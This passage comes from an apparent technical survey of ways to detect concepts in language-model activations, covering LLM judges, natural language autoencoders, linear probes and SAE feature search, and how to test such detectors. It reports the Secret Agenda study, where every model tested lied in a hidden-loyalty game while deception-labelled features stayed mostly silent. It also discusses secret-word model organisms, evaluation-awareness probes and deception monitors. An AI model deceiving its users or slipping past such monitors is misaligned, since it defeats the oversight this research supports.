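The two recovery columns differ because the judge accepts answers like "tree" for *leaf* and exact matching doesn't. Exact matching rejects almost a third of the informative answers from the weakest oracles, but only a twentieth of those from the strongest. It therefore exaggerates the difference between them, giving 59 percentage points instead of the judge's 48. Both methods rank the oracles in the same order, so the main finding doesn't depend on which near misses the judge accepts.

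A near miss is also weaker evidence than the word itself. A cooperative copy with the secret word *leaf* might well mention trees in its clue, and an oracle could answer "tree" because the copy was writing about trees. Near misses are more convincing in the condition where Bersia and Gaintseva replaced the copy's reply with neutral text such as "I understand", because that text contains no clue.

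A judge cannot recover a concept that the oracle leaves out of its answer. Even with credit for near misses, the oracles trained on the same secret word failed about half the time. But when the copies were giving clues, a simple classifier applied to these oracles' own activations picked the right word out of five about 93% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the copy rather than the word, but the activations clearly still contained the information needed to tell the words apart.

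The omission followed the oracle's training. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a copy with two secret words, *leaf* and *moon*. When it gave clues, the oracles assigned these average probabilities to the two words:

| Oracle | *leaf* | *moon* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on a copy hiding *leaf* | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on a copy hiding *moon* | 6.9% | 14.3% |

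Each specialised oracle was worst at its own word. It could also be confident when it got the word wrong, so an investigator couldn't rely on confidence to catch the error. A better safeguard is to read the same activations with a second, differently trained oracle and check cases where their answers differ.

### Rubrics for lists of tokens

A judge can also grade the ranked lists that lenses produce. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used a judge to test whether models choose words in English before writing them in another language. They applied the logit lens while four models wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then checked whether an English equivalent of each written word had appeared in the readout.

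Schut and colleagues first tried simpler ways of matching. WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it couldn't handle words like "on" or "they". Translation software often gave only one translation per word, which left out close synonyms. Translating whole sentences changed their structure and made it hard to tell which English word corresponded to each original word. They settled on GPT-4o and gave it the word, its context and a list of English tokens. It picked the closest token and graded it from 1 to 5, with 4 for a close synonym and 5 for an exact translation. A grade of 4 or more counted as a match.

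Their prompt shows why context matters. The Dutch word "bleek" can mean "turned out", so the single token "turned" gets a 5. "Vessel" gets only a 3 for the Dutch word for "vase", because its meaning is similar but distinct. But in another example, "how" gets a 4 for "waarop", which means "on which". That score seems generous, and examples like this lead the judge to score generously too.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have a language model judge a whole list of tokens at once. Their own model, Steerling-8B, has built-in directions for more than 33,000 named concepts. To check whether a direction represents its concept, they pass it through the output layer and give the top tokens to a Mistral model, along with the concept's label and a one-sentence description. The Mistral model rates the match from 1 to 5. Under its instructions,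 proper nouns, abbreviations, word pieces and related terms all count, so "Wiley" and "ISBN" are evidence for "academic publishers".

| Study | What the judge receives | How it treats related words |
|---|---|---|
| Bersia and Gaintseva | The secret word and an oracle's answers | 2 out of 3 for a close neighbour or clue, which counts as a match |
| Schut and colleagues | A word in context and a list of English tokens | 4 out of 5 for a close synonym, which counts; 3 for a similar but distinct meaning, which doesn't |
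| Madsen and colleagues | A label, a description and a list of top tokens | Related words and word pieces count as evidence |

The same pair of words could therefore pass one rubric and fail another. "Vessel" fails as a match for "vase" under the multilingual rubric, but it might pass as a clue in the guessing game. Match rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use similar rubrics.

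How a judge should treat related words also depends on what it is reading. Madsen and colleagues use another judge to decide whether a concept is present in a passage of text, and its instructions give the lowest score to a passage that merely uses related vocabulary. Related words are the only evidence available in a ranked list of tokens, but the subject can be stated explicitly in a passage or a written description. A detector for written descriptions should therefore usually be stricter.

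### Descriptions that invent details

The judge's task is harder when the readout itself may be false. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the autoencoders that describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description. They score the descriptions by the fraction of variance explained:

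$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is its description, $\hat h(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from the description, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Initial training on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text brings the models' score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

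A description can score high without being true, because the score measures only how well it helps the second model rebuild the activation. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B that replaced the initial summaries with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its two halves had evidently learned to encode the activations in false statements.

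Normal training also produces many invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). A judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had been reading. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

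The invented details tend to be wrong but fit the theme of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, where the description might name a king the text never mentions. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, and the description included three other names. A detector for *stage names* would have fired correctly on that description, but a detector for any of the three people would have fired incorrectly. The descriptions are also informative overall. Given only a description, a judge picked the true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

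The 76% to 93% range probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because a model can represent something that its text doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. A judge that checked this claim against the text so far would have called it unsupported. But when the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation and steered the model in the direction of the change, the model switched its rhyme about half the time, so the description had reflected a real plan. Detectors are usually meant to find what a model is thinking but hasn't written, and the source text can't confirm claims of that kind.

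*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that descriptions can also lose information specific to the source. So, as with a list of tokens, a concept's absence from a description doesn't show that it is absent from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so recurring claims deserve more weight. Exact matching can still work if the name is distinctive. The researchers searched the descriptions for language names in five conversations where Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched language, and found the new language named well before the switch. In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian after they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This supports the claim in the descriptions that the model was already representing Russian before it reached that word.

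### How judges err and how to check them

A judge given the target concept may find it in almost any readout. The simplest check is to mix in readouts from inputs where the concept is absent. In the guessing game, this would mean asking the judge whether answers about *flag* copies are close to *leaf*. If it accepted 10% of them, some of a 51% semantic recovery rate could be false matches. The same check works for lists of tokens. A list of a dozen English words will sometimes contain a fair match for a Dutch word by chance, and pairing each Dutch word with the list from a different sentence measures how often this happens.

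Unrelated inputs make this test too easy, so it should include near misses. Lek and colleagues pair each description with the description of a closely related text that has a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but differ on who lent it. They ask a judge who hasn't seen the text to answer the question from each description, and compute

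$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the two $z$ are the descriptions. A description that says only that someone lent a book scores zero. In the autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained, the average rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. At the end, the right description typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong one did. A detector for *deception* needs this kind of test, because a description of a model deceiving a user shares most of its words with one of a user deceiving a model.

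Limiting what each judge receives also helps. Lek and colleagues use separate judges for usefulness, support in the source text and writing quality, and give the source only to the judge of support. The other judges might otherwise credit the description with information found only in the source. The judge of support also has to quote the passage that justifies each verdict of "supported" or "contradicted". A program can check that the quotation appears in the source, but a person still has to check that it supports the verdict.

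People should also grade a sample without seeing the judge's grades. Schut and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. A sample of that size can reveal a bad rubric, but it can't show that the error rate is very low. Even if all 100 verdicts were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. For a rare concept, a 3% error rate on cases where the concept is absent would make most detections false. The sample should therefore include many cases without the concept, and extra cases near the cut-off, where a change of one grade changes the result.

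Human graders don't agree perfectly either. Madsen and colleagues asked people whether lists of words associated with a concept formed a recognisable idea, without showing them the concept's name. The graders said yes in 55% of cases and agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement). In a second round, people rated possible names for the lists, including decoys taken from neighbouring concepts. This round tested the concept names, but the same design would also work for testing a judge that rates tokens. A judge that gives a decoy nearly the same grade as the true concept is recognising little more than the general topic.

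## Using labelled examples and learned features instead of words

A language-model judge can accept "tree" for *leaf*, but the readout still has to put the activation into words first. A detector that learns from examples skips this step. To build one, researchers collect passages with and without the concept, run the model on both, and look for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. This method doesn't require a name for the concept, so it also works for concepts that have none.

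### From examples to a direction

The simplest such direction is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for passage $i$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The concept is present in $n_+$ passages and absent from $n_-$. The detector reports the concept as present if the inner product $\langle v, h \rangle$ exceeds a threshold.

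A logistic probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset $b$, and outputs a probability:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\langle w, h \rangle + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident wrong answers, and the last term keeps the weights small.

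Suppose two of the activation's numbers are each 2 units higher on average when the concept is present, but the second also varies by 10 units for unrelated reasons. The difference of means weights them equally, while a logistic probe learns to rely mostly on the first. This flexibility also lets the probe fit chance patterns in its training examples. With 4,096 weights and only 100 examples, it can usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

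### Probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for four abstract concepts. They wanted passages that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, so they built them in pairs:

1. They took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books on Project Gutenberg, keeping only coherent ones about people.
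2. They wrote a definition of each concept and revised it until it matched how they labelled examples by hand.
3. GPT-4o wrote two new passages with the sentence structure of each template, one with the concept and one without.
4. GPT-4o then labelled every passage using the definition, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels.
5. They removed any pair containing the concept's name or a close synonym, by searching for stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" for ambition, or "env" and "jealous" for envy.

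One template produced "I aim to reach a million followers this year" as an example of ambition and "I need the followers to see this" as an example without it. Each of the four datasets contains between 8,296 and 15,350 passages. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels 92% to 98% of the time, although for ambition and envy the researchers first left out passages whose human labels were doubtful.

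They tested seven models and found similar patterns in all of them. The table gives results for three of the models, using the activation at the passage's last token and the best of three layers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

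The probes don't need the concept's name, but they may still depend on other related words. When Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token vectors of a passage before the first layer of Llama-3-8B, where no token has any information about its neighbours, a probe for ambition still reached 87% accuracy. That probe can only use which words occur, so words like "aim" and "reach" may explain much of the 92% too. Training on shuffled labels brought accuracy down to about 50%, which shows that the probes learn a real difference between the passages, but that difference could be one of vocabulary.

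The labels also record whether a passage implies ambition, not whether the model represents it. A model could represent ambition while reading or writing a passage that doesn't imply it. The study doesn't test such cases or compare the probes with a word list applied to the same activations.

A second experiment used 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, only two of which contain the concept. On average across stories, the ambition probe's output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below it elsewhere. A probe that read the average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, because the thirty irrelevant sentences outweighed the two relevant ones. So the bag-of-words approach that did well on short passages fails on long ones.

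### Scoring a passage by its strongest tokens

A detector for whole passages has to combine many token scores into one, and the stories show why averaging is risky. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, recommend using only the highest. They give each token the score $s = \langle z, v_c \rangle$, where $z$ is its activation and $v_c$ is the concept's direction, and report the concept if

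$$\max_j \, \langle z_j, v_c \rangle \ge \tau$$

They choose the threshold $\tau$ on separate validation data.

Most tokens in a passage or picture that contains a concept are poor evidence for it. On OpenSurfaces, a set of pictures with labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from pictures without the concept, even at the best layer. But most pictures with the concept had at least one token above that threshold, which Goldberg and colleagues call a SuperActivator.

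The next table compares ways of combining scores in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using directions learned by a linear classifier. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The third column gives the best of five alternatives, including asking the model whether the concept is present.

| Dataset | Last token | Average of tokens | Best alternative | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
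| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Across six datasets, the method beat the best alternative by 6 to 14 points. F1 usually peaked when only the top 5–10% of tokens belonging to the concept passed the threshold. Lowering the threshold included more of these tokens, but also too many that didn't belong to the concept.

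Goldberg and colleagues attribute the strong tail to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from others. Some attention heads both look for a concept's direction and write along it. In a simplified model of such a head, token $i$'s score changes from one layer to the next as follows:

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

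A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so its own score rises more. For example, if ten tokens have scores of 2, 1 and eight zeros, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, one step changes the scores to 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the second and the rest grows from 1 to only 1.27. After many steps the highest scores would even out again, but real models seem to have too few layers for that. Removing such heads shrank the gap more than removing random heads did, which supports this explanation, though it doesn't explain why some tokens start with higher scores.

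As with word lists, searching more places produces more false alarms, so a threshold tuned on short passages will be too low for long ones.

### Searching feature labels by meaning

An SAE has already learned thousands of feature directions without labelled examples, so the user only has to choose among them. Users usually do this by searching the features' text labels for a keyword, which is exact-term matching again.

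A relevant feature's label may not contain the concept's name. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) examines ten features connected with deception in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output. The two most central features each accounted for 60% of the input features in the circuit, compared with an average of 16% for the others. They are labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", so a search for "deception" would find neither.

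One remedy is to embed whole labels and rank them by cosine similarity to a query such as "deceiving someone". The label "obscuring information" should then rank well above labels about cooking. A label also gives the embedding model more context than a single word.

Someone who doesn't know what to search for can browse features instead. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, a tool that embeds the labels of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 and arranges the features on a map with several levels, placing those with similar labels close together. The top level shows a few landmark features, and selecting one opens the region around it. The researchers used this to go from a general area for punctuation to a feature for dashes and list markers. They demonstrate the tool on examples but don't measure whether it finds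 more relevant features than a keyword search.

A language model can also check every label. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) asks GPT-4.1-nano for a yes-or-no answer on whether each label relates to a topic such as programming or mathematics. Expanding the query takes less compute. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a keyword search of texts, using a model to suggest ten words or phrases likely to occur in a matching text. One could easily adapt the prompt to labels.

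### When the label is wrong about the feature

All these searches use only a feature's label, so they can't correct a bad one. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of bad label. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt", so a search for clothing would return it and a search for experience would miss it. Other labels are too broad, and some mention only one of several unrelated things the feature responds to.

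Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, measured how well labels predict what features respond to. They had a language model write ten texts to fit each label, then checked whether the feature responded more strongly to these than to 1,000 random texts. For SAE labels from the public site Neuronpedia, the average AUC was 0.54 in GPT-2 Small and 0.62 in Gemma (guessing gives 0.5). They tested only a selection of features, but on these figures a label is weak evidence that its feature will respond to the concept.

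Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, gives each feature five labels. For single neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the earlier labels. But for the SAE features in Gemma, the best label had an AUC of only 0.54, lower than the single label from Neuronpedia.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety detector that relies on feature labels could miss lies. The experiment adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. A model learns that it is secretly the leader of one side, and the other players demand to know its loyalty. Telling the truth probably loses the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the lies. The only feature that fired reliably was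 labelled "secrecy in interactions". In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down didn't stop the lying.

The results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. The features were probably inactive because they respond to text *about* deception, and a successful lie reads like an ordinary statement with none of that vocabulary. In both studies, features for secrecy mattered more than features for deception, so a search for one should include the other.

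### Choosing features by example

Labelled examples can select features without using the labels at all. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this for an image generator, in order to add objects to pictures or remove them. A segmentation model marks where the object is in each picture. The method then ranks each feature by how much larger its share of the total activation is on that object than on other objects:

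$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is feature $i$'s average activation on the object, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average on the other objects. A logistic probe then uses only the top $k$ features to tell the object from the background of the same picture. Since the object and background come from the same pictures, differences in style between pictures can't separate them. The method keeps the smallest $k$, up to 64, that gives at least 95% of the accuracy of a probe using every feature.

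Selecting features by example fails when the examples differ in more than the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features that were more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning, for example by adding three words at the start. This increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting small effects. In the seven model and layer combinations they report in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

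They gave 248 of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to construct counterexamples. A false positive was non-reasoning text that produced at least half of the feature's highest activation. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that produced less than a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

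This is a very strict test, and a feature that fails it could still be useful on ordinary text. The test also gives little evidence about combinations of features. But Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem: SAE training penalises activity, so small components tend to disappear. Suppose a cue word contributes 1 unit along one direction, while the reasoning is spread over 100 directions at 0.1 units each. Both parts have the same overall length, but a penalty that removes everything below 0.2 keeps the cue and deletes the reasoning.

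Even a simple concept with perfect labels rarely has a single feature that closely matches it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the first letters of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. For each of 36 SAEs and 26 letters, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 pairs. Choosing the feature with the best F1 instead also gave 5%.

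In 55% of pairs, the feature covered almost all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only a little over a third of its firings would be correct. The extra tokens tended to have the letter near the start. For instance, the feature for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The tokens these features missed were mostly non-English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber".

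Ordinary tests can miss such a mismatch. A written rule for the *b* feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The sample contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so being too broad barely lowered the rule's score.

Another problem is absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. In one SAE, the feature for *s* missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. A detector for a broad concept may therefore need several features, just as a word list for *citrus* needs "orange" and "lemon".

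### When examples are better than a longer word list

Labelled examples are most useful for abstract concepts that people can recognise but can't easily reduce to a list of words, such as envy or the past tense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can use the past tense without any related word appearing in the readout. There also have to be enough examples. The four-concept probes had thousands, while the regions that Tang and colleagues defined using 50 examples included far too many other activations. The same labelled passages can be used to train a probe for any model whose activations are available.

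Without labels, a word list is the better choice, since anyone can write one in minutes. Ranked lists of tokens are also better for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A probe for envy will never reveal that a model is counting characters, but someone reading a list of the model's top tokens might notice the numbers. Researchers can also use a token list to find a possible concept, then train a probe for it on labelled passages.

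The main risk with a probe is that it will fail on text from a new domain. The test passages for the four concepts came from the same generator and prompts as the training passages, and Abdelwahab and colleagues caution that the probes' accuracy may not carry over to unfamiliar text. A probe that learned ambition from sentences about athletes and followers might fail on a coding agent's logs, and the same could happen to probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Labelling about a hundred passages from the new domain should expose a serious failure, and the probe can then be retrained on a fresh set of labelled passages.

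## Testing a wider detector against term matching

Since even useless extra words can add to a detector's hits, it proves little that a wider detector finds more cases than the concept's name does. A fair test takes eight steps:

1. Get labels from a source other than the words on the list. Otherwise the list and the labels will agree by construction.
2. Run both detectors on the same activations, layers and positions, so that only the matching rule differs.
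3. Compare them at the same false-alarm rate, because loosening any detector gives it more hits.
4. Run random word lists of the same size and frequency, to measure how much of the score comes from length alone.
5. Test four kinds of case: the concept with its name, the concept without it, the name without the concept, and neither. An average over a convenient mix can hide a detector that reacts only to the name.
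6. Train a simple classifier on the input text. If it does as well, reading activations has added nothing measurable.
7. Choose words, layers and thresholds on data kept apart from the test data.
8. Change the activation along the detected directions and check whether the output changes, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use.

### Labels and matched activations

Planting the concept gives the cleanest labels. A prompt can tell the model to think about citrus fruits, or ask a question that it can answer only by using the concept, such as the one about the spider's legs. Training can also plant a concept. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes models that were each trained to hide a different secret word, subtracts the original model's activations from theirs, and uses a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference.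 It then counts how often the descriptions for each model mention each secret word.

Every model is a positive case for its own word and a negative case for every other word, so one experiment measures both hits and false alarms. In Qwen2.5-7B, training the autoencoder raised mentions of the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on the test models. In Gemma-3-12B, the untrained autoencoder confused *flag* with *blue* 6.1% of the time, but after training no wrong word came up in more than 1% of a model's descriptions.

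Training can also give the concept a visible sign, such as the symbol that the model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* prints when it classifies a prompt as a test. Human annotation works for concepts that researchers can't plant, though it labels the text rather than what the model represents. Labels from a keyword search should be avoided. If a transcript is labeled deceptive because it contains "lie" or "mislead", a term list with those words will appear to work very well regardless of what the model represented.

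Both detectors should read the same activations. If the wider one searches 25 layers and the other searches one, the extra layers may explain the extra hits. The text should also match. Sutradhar and Roger compared models that accept a false fact with models that reject it. These models would normally write different answers, so Sutradhar and Roger took the rejecting models' activations over answers that an accepting model had written. They also ran their list of falsity words with an empty system prompt, which shows how often the words appear when there is no planted fact to doubt.

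### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 activations, matching the concept's name found 40 of the 100 cases with 10 false alarms, and matching a list of 30 related words found 70 with 90 false alarms. Because the list is much less strict, a fair comparison requires a graded score for each detector, such as the best rank of any accepted word or the words' summed probability. We can then adjust the thresholds until both detectors raise the same number of false alarms.

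Suppose the concept is *spider*, and two different lists, A and B, both find 70 cases with 90 false alarms. Changing the thresholds could give these results:

| Detector (invented counts) | Hits at 90 false alarms | Hits at 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 69 | 40 |
| List A | 70 | 36 |
| List B | 70 | 58 |

At 90 false alarms, neither list has a real advantage over the name, so someone who can tolerate that many could loosen the threshold for the name instead. At 10 false alarms, list A does slightly worse than the name and list B does much better.

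The lists could differ like this because their extra hits have different sources. Suppose list A gets most of its hits from words like "web" and "silk", which score just as highly in texts about websites and shirts. Any threshold that excludes those texts will then also exclude many texts about spiders. List B's hits might contain several spider words at once, while its false alarms contain only one word from the list, with a low probability. A stricter threshold would then remove mostly false alarms.

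The ranking can depend on the false-alarm rate, so it is best to set the rate before looking at the results, based on how many alarms someone can realistically check.

Part of any difference between the two detectors is due to chance. Both run on the same activations, so only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose that at 10 false alarms, list B finds 22 cases that the name misses, and the name finds 4 that list B misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

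The false-alarm rate is less certain. Ten false alarms in 900 activations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2%. If a monitor may raise only one false alarm per thousand activations, testing it would require 10,000 activations without the concept to see even ten false alarms.

### Random word lists

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, show that a word count can mislead badly without a control. They counted 38 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore". A standard estimator, which uses only whether each word occurs in a paper, put the share of assisted papers in 2025 at 47%. The same calculation on ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "redshift", gave 51%. Fifteen common hedges, chosen to match the frequency of the 38 words, gave a similar figure.

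This happened because the main text of a typical paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, which gave any word more chances to occur at least once. Counting occurrences per word of text removed most of the effect, and Saad and Ting's own model, which counts this way, gives a share of 54%. A detector that fires when a listed word reaches the top ten anywhere in a passage has the same weakness as the standard estimator. If the prompts with the concept are longer, a list of random words will separate them from the others.

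To build a random list for a readout, one can replace each listed token with another that enters the top ten about as often on neutral text. Spelling variants tend to move up and down the ranking together, so if the real list has four forms of "spider", the random list needs four forms of some other word. Scoring a thousand random lists gives a range for comparison. If 200 of them score as high as the real list, the choice of words contributes little to its score.

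A word list for a neighbouring concept tests whether the detector is specific to its own concept, while random lists don't. If words for insects pick out the *spider* cases as well as the spider words do, the detector has found something like *small animals*.

Probes need a different control, because a probe can memorise which words go with which label. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trains a probe to recognise parts of speech, then trains it again after giving each word a random part of speech, so that "of" might be labelled a noun every time it occurs. A probe that relied only on word identity would do equally well on both sets of labels.

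### Four kinds of test case

| | Name in the text | Name not in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | "A spider ran across the bath" | "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" |
| Concept absent | "The search engine's spider indexed the page" | "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" |

Most people widen a detector to find more prompts that involve a concept without naming it, so recall on those prompts should be reported separately. Prompts that contain the word "spider" but don't involve the concept show whether the detector reacts to the word instead. If a test set contains neither kind of prompt, a search for "spider" would get a perfect score.

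*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations and steering models with them, describes how to write passages of the bottom-left kind. A language model lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes passages that use them with a meaning unrelated to the concept.

Passages meant to imply a target word without using it are easy to get wrong. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting sets of examples for a target word, lists two common faults. The target word can slip into the clues that are supposed to imply it, and the two sets can differ in style, so that the resulting direction encodes the format. Searching for the target word and its variants catches the first fault. Writing each pair of passages from the same template, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did for ambition and envy, helps with the second.

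### Where false alarms come from

Opposites are mainly a problem for detectors based on geometry, because "honest" may well be close to *deception*. A stricter similarity threshold won't necessarily help, since an opposite can be closer than a synonym. Subtracting a score for the honesty words can help, but the difference can be close to zero when a model is weighing up whether to be honest, a case that a safety monitor should probably catch. The test set should therefore include passages about honesty and passages about choosing whether to be honest.

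Saad and Ting had trouble with ambiguous names when they searched for statements in which authors admit to using a language model. In astronomy, Gemini is also the name of a pair of telescopes, and some researchers have colleagues called Claude. They therefore accepted these names only with a company or version name attached. They tested this fix on roughly 160,000 papers from before 2023, when no such tools existed, and none triggered the detector. Text that can't contain the concept is a useful negative set because nobody has to label it.

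Their search found 546 papers in total. They read the sentence behind each detection and rejected 33. In 13 of these, the authors said that they had not used a language model. In another 17, they discussed language models or quoted a journal's policy without saying that they had used one. The other three were template statements with no information about the writing.

Negation is harder to recognise in a ranked list of tokens than in a sentence, because the list has no word order. If "not" and "deceive" are both in the top ten, the activation may encode a decision not to deceive someone, or "not" may apply to something else. Adding words to the list can't resolve this ambiguity. A written description of the activation can express a negation, and a probe can learn from negated examples.

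For J-lens readouts, merely mentioning the concept may be the most common cause of false alarms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several prompts for a model copying an unrelated sentence. Some tell it to concentrate on a concept, some name the concept without instruction, some forbid thinking about it ("whatever you do, do not think about X"), and some call it irrelevant to the task. A trial counts as positive if the concept's word ranks first in at least one layer and position.

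When the prompt didn't refer to the concept, the rate was about zero. On the tasks with categories and arithmetic, a bare mention brought the word to the top in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Forbidding the thought left the rate at about the level of a bare mention. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced the rate well below that level in every model tested, but it was still above zero. So a prompt that says to ignore spiders can set off a spider detector that would otherwise have stayed silent. (The character-counting task didn't follow this pattern, possibly because it is harder to do and to describe.)

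These may not be errors, since the model does seem to represent the concept. But a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone, so a monitor for actual deception needs negative cases that mention it innocently, such as a news story about fraud or a system prompt that forbids lying.

Planted concepts need the same control. The prompt in the citrus experiment contains the phrase "citrus fruits", so some of the signal may come from the phrase itself. A better comparison prompt would name citrus fruits without asking the model to think about them.

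### What a classifier can learn from the text alone

A detector can pass all these tests and still pick up only information that is available from the prompt's text. The simplest check is to compare it with a bag-of-words classifier, which learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. This classifier uses only how often each word occurs, ignoring word order and the model's activations.

*AxBench* includes this check for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 144 labelled training passages per concept. The bag of words had an average AUC of 0.914. The best detector that used activations, the difference of means, scored 0.942, and a linear probe scored 0.940. SAE features chosen by their labels scored only 0.695. Choosing the feature by labelled examples instead raised this to 0.917, about the same as the bag of words. When Wu and colleagues added negatives until only about 1% of passages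 contained the concept, the ranking of the methods barely changed, although two of the weaker ones got substantially worse.

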